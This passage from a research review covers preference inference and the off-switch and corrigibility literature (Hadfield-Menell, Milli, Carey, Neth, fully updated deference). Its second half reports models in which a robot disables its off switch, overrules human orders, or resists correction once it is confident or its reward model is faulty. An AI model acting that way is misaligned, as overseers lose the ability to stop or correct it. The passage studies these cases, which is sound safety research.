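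Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any pair people would find reasonable is more complicated than these degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A reasonable pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to include that difference. This is the weaker part of their argument, and they call it a conjecture. It shows that a reasonable account of a person is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might well simulate someone with wants and biases.

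One could also object that the argument proves too much, since it would seem to show that physicists can't find the laws of nature. A "law" stating that exactly the observed events happen would fit every observation. But physicists mostly use a theory as a whole, to predict events, and two theories that always give the same predictions are equally useful for that. A machine that serves someone separates the reward function from the planner and maximises that reward function, so two pairs of planner and reward function with identical predictions can lead it to do opposite things.

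### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, which *Normative assumptions* defines as those that distinguish between planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy. Adding such an assumption is like changing the prior over pairs, except that no later evidence can test it.

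One candidate assumption is that people's expressions of regret are true. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy when they get the sword and unhappy when they get the iPhone. The assumption lets us conclude that they prefer the sword, and rules out the possibility that they want the iPhone and enjoy saying otherwise. It doesn't show that they are rational, because they might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at getting what they want that they tell the truth by accident.

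More behaviour now helps, however. If the person repeatedly takes steps to get the sword, the account in which they are rational explains both their words and their actions, while the alternatives need one planner for the words and another for the actions. A preference for simpler explanations can then favour the rational account. The assumption that people mean what they say also fails in obvious cases, such as when the person thanks a relative for the present. The designer could ask people which expressions of regret are sincere, but would then have to assume that those answers are true.

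*Normative assumptions need not be complex* points out that a normative assumption can be much shorter than the reward function it identifies. Nobody has to write down everything people want, so the problem is less hopeless than the theorem suggests.

Another possibility is to examine the reasoning inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win his money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in either case. Reading the algorithm she was following would show us whether she used the cards or his manner, but only if we already knew which parts of it represented the cards, his manner and her chance of winning. Those parts are very hard to identify in a brain, though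 they are easy to label in a program.

### Learning the planner from demonstrations

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested how much a machine can learn about the planner with a few modest assumptions. One is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone is not enough, because someone who minimised their reward in every task would also satisfy it. The paper therefore tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm. The first algorithm is given the person's reward in some tasks. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal.

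Both algorithms represent the planner as a neural network structured like an ordinary planning algorithm. The network repeatedly updates the value of each square in a grid from the values of its neighbours, but its weights are adjustable, so it can also represent someone who plans badly. To make the network's actions match the person's, each algorithm adjusts the weights if the rewards are known, or holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards if the weights are known.

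The first algorithm trained the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The second had 8,000 demonstrations but no known rewards. It trained the planner on simulated agents that choose perfectly, used that planner to make a first estimate of the rewards, and then adjusted the planner and the estimates together to fit the real demonstrations.

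The demonstrators were also simulated, and moved around random 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. One planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one was myopic, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve. The researchers scored each method by planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred, then measuring the true reward earned as a percentage of the maximum possible. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate a perfect planner or a Boltzmann-rational one, and then left it unchanged.

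| Demonstrators | Assume perfect choice | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, with some known rewards | Learn, starting near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 86.6% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Six with noise | 47.4% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| All twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Both learning methods did better on average than either fixed assumption. A designer who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy could have averaged 85.7% by assuming perfect choice for the first row and Boltzmann rationality for the second. The method that started near optimal scored barely more than that, so most of its advantage may have come from detecting noise rather than learning particular biases. The method with known rewards seems to have learned more than whether the demonstrator was noisy. With the two noisy demonstrators who discounted hyperbolically, it scored about 98% and 99%,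 while the Boltzmann assumption scored 77% and 75%.

A machine could also do well at the task without learning every reward correctly, because once it worked out which square was best, it could go there and stay. The researchers suggest this is why assuming perfect choice did so well with demonstrators who were biased but not noisy, since most of them eventually reached the best square.

### What the neural network costs

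A neural network only approximates planning, and this lowered the scores considerably. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the perfect demonstrator rose to 98.1%, from about 87% with the learned planners. For the five biased demonstrators without noise, the exact planner averaged 95% and the learned planners 87%, even though the exact planner wrongly assumed that the demonstrators chose almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases.

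That conclusion holds only for the demonstrators without noise. With the noisy ones, the exact planner averaged 48%, far below either learning method. An exact planner that assumed Boltzmann noise would have been a fairer baseline, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment also dates from 2019, so better networks might reduce the loss.

No improvement to the network would make the extra assumptions unnecessary. When the researchers left out the near-optimal start and trained planner and rewards together from scratch, the average score fell to 2.6%. It was the same for all twelve demonstrators, so the inferred rewards apparently had nothing to do with what the demonstrators wanted. This version was nevertheless the best at predicting what they would do in new grids. For the demonstrator who planned perfectly, the results were:

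| Method | Actions predicted correctly in new grids | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

(Several actions are often equally good, so high accuracy is difficult for any method.) A designer who chose between these methods by their predictive accuracy would have picked the worst one.

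The assumptions are harder to satisfy with real people. Someone may plan a journey carefully and their finances badly, so a planner learned from one task could produce wrong inferences about another. Researchers also can't easily find tasks in which they know what people want, and Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase has the same difficulty.

### How economists separate wants from beliefs

Economists began working on a closely related problem in the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. They want to know how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. For example, Denmark's high tax on new cars had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do, so economists inferred what car buyers want and simulated the effect. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this work with IRL and finds that the two fields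 use much the same mathematics, including the soft Bellman equations.

When Ana takes the park path, an economist assumes that she had a reason the researcher couldn't see, such as a sore foot or bread already at home, and that her choice was the best available given everything she knew. This assumption removes most of the ambiguity about the planner, because people then make mistakes only when they have false beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Researchers still have to separate those beliefs from what people want.

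Behaviour doesn't contain enough information to do this. Suppose there are 10 states with three actions in each. A complete record of behaviour gives 20 independent numbers, since the three probabilities in each state add up to 1. But there are 30 unknown rewards, 270 unknown beliefs about which state follows each action, and an unknown discount factor. Economists therefore restrict the unknowns:

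| Restriction | What it makes possible | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People's beliefs match the real odds ("rational expectations") | Estimating beliefs from what actually happened | Ana thinks the bakery shuts an hour later than it does |
| The discount factor is known | Treating any remaining impatience as part of what people want | People discount more steeply than the researcher assumes |
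| One action in every state has a known reward (an "anchor") | Working out all the other rewards, given beliefs and the discount factor | The anchor is worth more or less than assumed |
| The rewards are known | Inferring beliefs, if these have a simple enough form | People also care about something else |
| The same people act in two sufficiently different environments | Finding the rewards up to a constant | People plan differently in the two environments |

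An anchor can be natural and still be wrong. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, the researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero, which let them infer what each further episode was worth to the reader. But stopping can have value of its own, such as more sleep for someone reading at two in the morning. If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model will still fit the readers' behaviour perfectly.

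Rawat and Rust show that a perfect fit to someone's choices is little evidence that the inferred reward is right. If the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it, Ana's two routes get rewards of −0.13 for the high street and −2.13 for the park, and the Boltzmann rule reproduces her 88 evenings in 100 exactly. These rewards contain nothing about bread or minutes, so if the bakery moved to the park, the prediction would still be that she takes the high street. This method is a noisy version of the account in which Ana wants to do whatever she already does.

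When researchers know the reward, they can also trace an apparent error to a false belief. A 2025 study of professional tennis players assumed that servers want only to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The researchers could then infer how servers believed the direction of each serve affected their chances, and they attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Reddy and colleagues similarly used known goals to infer what Lunar Lander players believed about gravity.

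This approach has succeeded in two field experiments, where models estimated from the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave, which is harder than predicting more of the same behaviour. But the models assumed that people do the best they can given their beliefs, and accurate predictions don't show that the people in the experiments weren't making mistakes. Rawat and Rust themselves doubt that people are perfect optimisers, since a chess program can now beat any human player. They report relatively little work on inferring what people want when their ability to plan is limited, or on distinguishing an inability to plan from a false belief. Methods that learn directly from records of what happened have a similar problem, because they implicitly assume that people's expectations match what actually happens.

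### Do large datasets of choices supply the theory?

*Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, by Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, cites several studies in which neural networks predicted people's decisions better than models based on psychological theory. Neural networks can also help to improve a theory. In 2021, Peterson and others built the assumptions of different theories into neural networks and compared these networks with an unconstrained one. A version of prospect theory performed as well as the unconstrained network once the researchers let loss aversion and the distortion of probabilities depend on the context.

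Reichman and colleagues argue that we can sometimes predict people's decisions efficiently and still have no practical way to explain them in the form we want. Suppose people buy a car if it has enough of the features they care about, and a researcher wants to know which features those are. Computer scientists expect no fast general method for finding a checklist that fits the data, in which each feature either counts or doesn't. If each feature can have any weight, including a small or negative one, standard methods find a good fit quickly. The resulting formula predicts purchases well but may give some weight to every feature, so it doesn't show which ones people care about.

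Even a perfect explanation of this kind would not be enough for reward inference. A network trained on choices calculates how likely each choice is in a given situation, but a human model has to calculate how likely it is for someone with a given reward function, and records of choices don't include that function. With gambles, researchers can fill the gap by assuming that people want as much money as possible on average, which makes an aversion to losses a bias. But as with prospect bias, the aversion could equally be part of the reward function, and no number of recorded choices would show which is right.

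Language models may be more useful here, because they learn from text in which people discuss what they want and complain about their own mistakes. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a designer gives a machine a few labelled examples, such as someone paying more because of an irrelevant number, marked as a bias. The machine learns from these roughly what a bias is, and can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without the examples, it could treat all this text as just more human behaviour to predict.

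In the pessimistic case, wants and biases are too entangled to separate with a few examples. Armstrong thinks that anchoring, such as paying more because of an irrelevant number, is formally very close to having a taste, while hindsight bias and racial bias seem quite different from each other. A machine might label the designer's examples correctly and go wrong everywhere else. Greater intelligence would not help, because the examples would not determine which distinction to draw.

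Horter and colleagues' language model judge is some evidence for the optimistic possibility, since nobody had to write a formula for each bias. But its questions had correct answers, so it did not have to decide whether someone who keeps buying doughnuts is weak-willed or likes doughnuts.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same wants underlie both, any difference between them must come from bias. Such comparisons could reduce the number of examples a designer has to label. But as with Carl's salads and doughnuts, they don't show whether the action or the approval is the mistake.

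A machine could ask people whether a choice was a mistake, but they disagree about what counts as one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people gave different answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and disagreed about which answer was rational. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. In another study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Even if a language model learned to predict all of these judgements accurately, the designer would still have to decide whose judgement the machine should use.

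## When should a machine defer to a person it models as error-prone?

Whether a machine should defer to a person's judgement becomes urgent when she tells it to stop. If the machine has already inferred what she wants, and its model of her allows for errors, it may conclude that the order is a mistake.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the decision to defer with a robot and a person who share a payoff. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch first. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

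Suppose she never makes mistakes, so she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. If the robot waits for her decision, it gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, whereas it always gets U by acting at once and 0 by switching itself off. So waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the robot thinks U could have either sign, however confident it is about which.

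A robot is about to carry soup across Ana's rug. Crossing is worth 2 if she doesn't mind and −2 if she does, and not crossing is worth 0. The robot is 80% sure that she doesn't mind, so crossing at once is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 on average. If Ana never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average.

### When the person makes mistakes

If Ana is Boltzmann-rational, she makes the right decision with probability q = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)). Let p be the robot's confidence that crossing is fine. Then

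value of crossing at once = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

value of waiting = 2pq − 2(1 − p)(1 − q) = 2(p + q − 1)

Waiting is better by 2(q − p). A robot that leans towards crossing should therefore wait only if Ana is more likely to be right than it is. (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the game to two probabilities of this kind.) The last three columns show how much the robot gains by waiting:

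| Ana's β | Chance that she is right | Robot 80% sure | Robot 90% sure | Robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.52 |

When the robot is 80% sure, its incentive to wait disappears once β drops below 0.69. At any finite β, the incentive disappears once the robot is confident enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for someone who might make a mistake.

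Sometimes that is what we would want. Their example is a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the gain from waiting is

σ² × (how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

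The first term is the benefit of her knowing what she wants. The second is what the robot would lose if her decisions were as unrelated to U as a power cut.

A designer could make the robot wait more often by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced the value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

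### Which mistakes, and how many

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief and any pattern of error. They need only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting at once if the losses she would prevent are larger, on average, than the gains she would block. (One term in their printed theorem is wrong, but their proof has it right.)

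*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which very few mistakes are enough to stop a machine from asking. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice never errs. Asking adds so little because the chance that she dislikes the hotel is only 10%, and the average loss if she does is only 5. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

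Neth assumes that Alice is equally likely to err whatever is at stake. Under the Boltzmann rule, most of her mistakes would concern hotels she hardly cares about. Rob would then keep asking her as long as β stayed above about 0.15, the level at which she would be wrong about 8% of the time. So if Alice is wrong 5% of the time, Rob will ask her when it assumes Boltzmann errors, but not when it assumes, like Neth, that her error rate is the same at any stakes.

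Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, listening would never make it worse off. But if she errs 2% of the time, Rob would book the hotel even after she said no. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. Neth objects that whether the machine defers depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to get right.

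Even a perfectly rational person may not be worth deferring to if the machine knows something that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code that will delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

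| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, she should stop it when she has version 1.0 and allow it when she has version 2.0, and the pair average 1. They average 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, because she no longer blocks older code that would have worked on version 1.0. Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine that sees everything the person sees never needs to defer to her, and that giving her more information can make it defer less. Their model assumes that asking has no drawback. In the soup example, when the robot is 99% sure, waiting for an Ana who never makes mistakes gains only 0.02, so even a slight interruption would outweigh the gain.

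### Overruling an order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot's confidence comes from the person's own orders. In each round she orders an action, and the robot infers her reward function from all her orders so far, then either obeys or does something else. If its model of her is right, a robot that chooses the best action under its average estimate of her reward function never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. It does better whenever her mistakes give it reason to disobey. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overruling her, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

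Suppose someone orders A four times and then orders B. As in the earlier example with the same five choices, a robot that assumes β = 1 is still 95% sure that they want A, so it brings A. If the order for B was a slip, the robot has corrected it. But the person may have ordered B deliberately because A is a bag of peanuts and a guest with an allergy has arrived, and the robot's model doesn't include guests. If the person keeps ordering B, the robot will overrule the first three orders for B, be undecided after the fourth, and obey only from the fifth onward.

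Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where the reward depended on ten features. A robot that lacked some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

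A wrong β did no harm to a robot that uses the single reward function that best fits the orders, because the error only rescales that function. A wrong β can harm a Bayesian robot because that robot also uses a prior.

They also propose a way for the robot to check its model early on. A robot that uses the best-fitting reward will obey a person's first order if some reward function in its model makes that order the best choice. So the robot obeys every order for the first few rounds (ten in their simulation) and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than an unchecked one when its model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

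Like a low fitted β, this check flags behaviour the model can't explain. It would miss the guest with the allergy, because the model can explain each order for B as a liking for B.

### When the machine's own model is wrong

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the case for deference needs a machine with well-calibrated uncertainty about its objective and a person whose interventions are rational enough to be informative. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when the machine's uncertainty leaves out the truth. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

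In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. The robot has to learn from a person's orders which kind of person she is. But in one robot out of ten, a programming error has turned a minus sign into a plus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever she orders. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which makes the average result about −1 even if the robot makes the best choice in every other case.

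Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. The faulty robot treats an order to stop as evidence about which kind of person gave the order, but believes that both kinds want the robot to continue. If the switch works whatever the robot believes, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9.

That solution fails if the robot can bypass the switch. Carey considers rewarding the robot for letting itself be switched off, but a large reward makes robots that work properly switch themselves off too. If the reward equals what the robot expects to get by continuing, the robot is indifferent, so even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch will make it do so.

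Carey also describes a robot that would pass Milli and colleagues' check and still do harm. The robot treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action, and always performs the bad one. When the person repeatedly orders the good action, the robot predicts her orders perfectly, concludes that its model is sound, and starts doing the bad one.

### A machine with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the soup example, learning for certain whether Ana minds is worth 1.6 to a robot that is 80% sure, while waiting for her decision is worth only 1.36 if her β is 1.

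Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. If people's choices depend on what they want, a machine has reason to defer to them, but it can also learn what they want by watching them. Once it has learned everything its model allows, it gains nothing from being corrected. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't give it a reason to defer, because it will maximise the average of the remaining reward functions as it would a fixed goal.

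The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a reply from MIRI, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group at Berkeley. The objection is harmless if the machine ends up with the right reward function, because deferring would then only let people's mistakes back in. It matters if the machine's model of people leads it to the wrong one. If Carl is giving in to temptation, a machine that assumes he has no bias will dismiss his order to stop bringing doughnuts as noise. Arbital accepts that a prior that reliably led to the right goal would remove most of the difficulty, but nobody knows how to write one.

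### Doubt and obedience

Milli and colleagues suggest giving the machine a wider range of models. Carey objects that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is too much to compute, and that it would still resist correction of any kind of error its designers had left out.

Designers can also keep the machine uncertain about the human model, but this alone may not make it defer. If Ana is equally likely to be right 95% or 55% of the time, then for a single decision she counts as right 75% of the time, and a robot that is 80% sure will not defer to her. Doubt about the human model helps if it also weakens what the robot has already inferred. Suppose the robot started with even odds and reached 80% by watching Ana. If there is an even chance that the behaviour it saw was uninformative, its confidence drops to 65%, and it should defer. The robot therefore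 needs to doubt its reading of her past behaviour more than it doubts her current decision.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a request to shut down is itself strong evidence that continuing could be disastrous. A machine would ignore an emphatic warning only if it were badly confused about what people want or didn't care, and Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects such a machine needs to argue for it. The comparison of prevented losses with blocked gains partly supports Thorstad, because the more harm a person might be preventing, the more mistakes a machine should tolerate from her. A single wrong sign leaves Carey's faulty robot badly confused about what people want, but Carey assumed the 10% error rate for illustration and didn't estimate it.

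A designer can also make obedience a rule that doesn't depend on what the machine has inferred. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this by ranking deference above the machine's task. A large penalty for disobedience would not be enough, because a penalty of 1,000 can't deter a machine that believes continuing is worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes from this that the command to stop must take absolute priority over every other objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to add acceptance of correction to any goal, even one that doesn't match what people want.

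Under such a rule, the machine gives up whatever it could have gained by overruling mistakes, and it must treat a toddler's order to stop the same as an engineer's. The designer can decide in advance whose orders count, but that requires judging who is likely to make mistakes.
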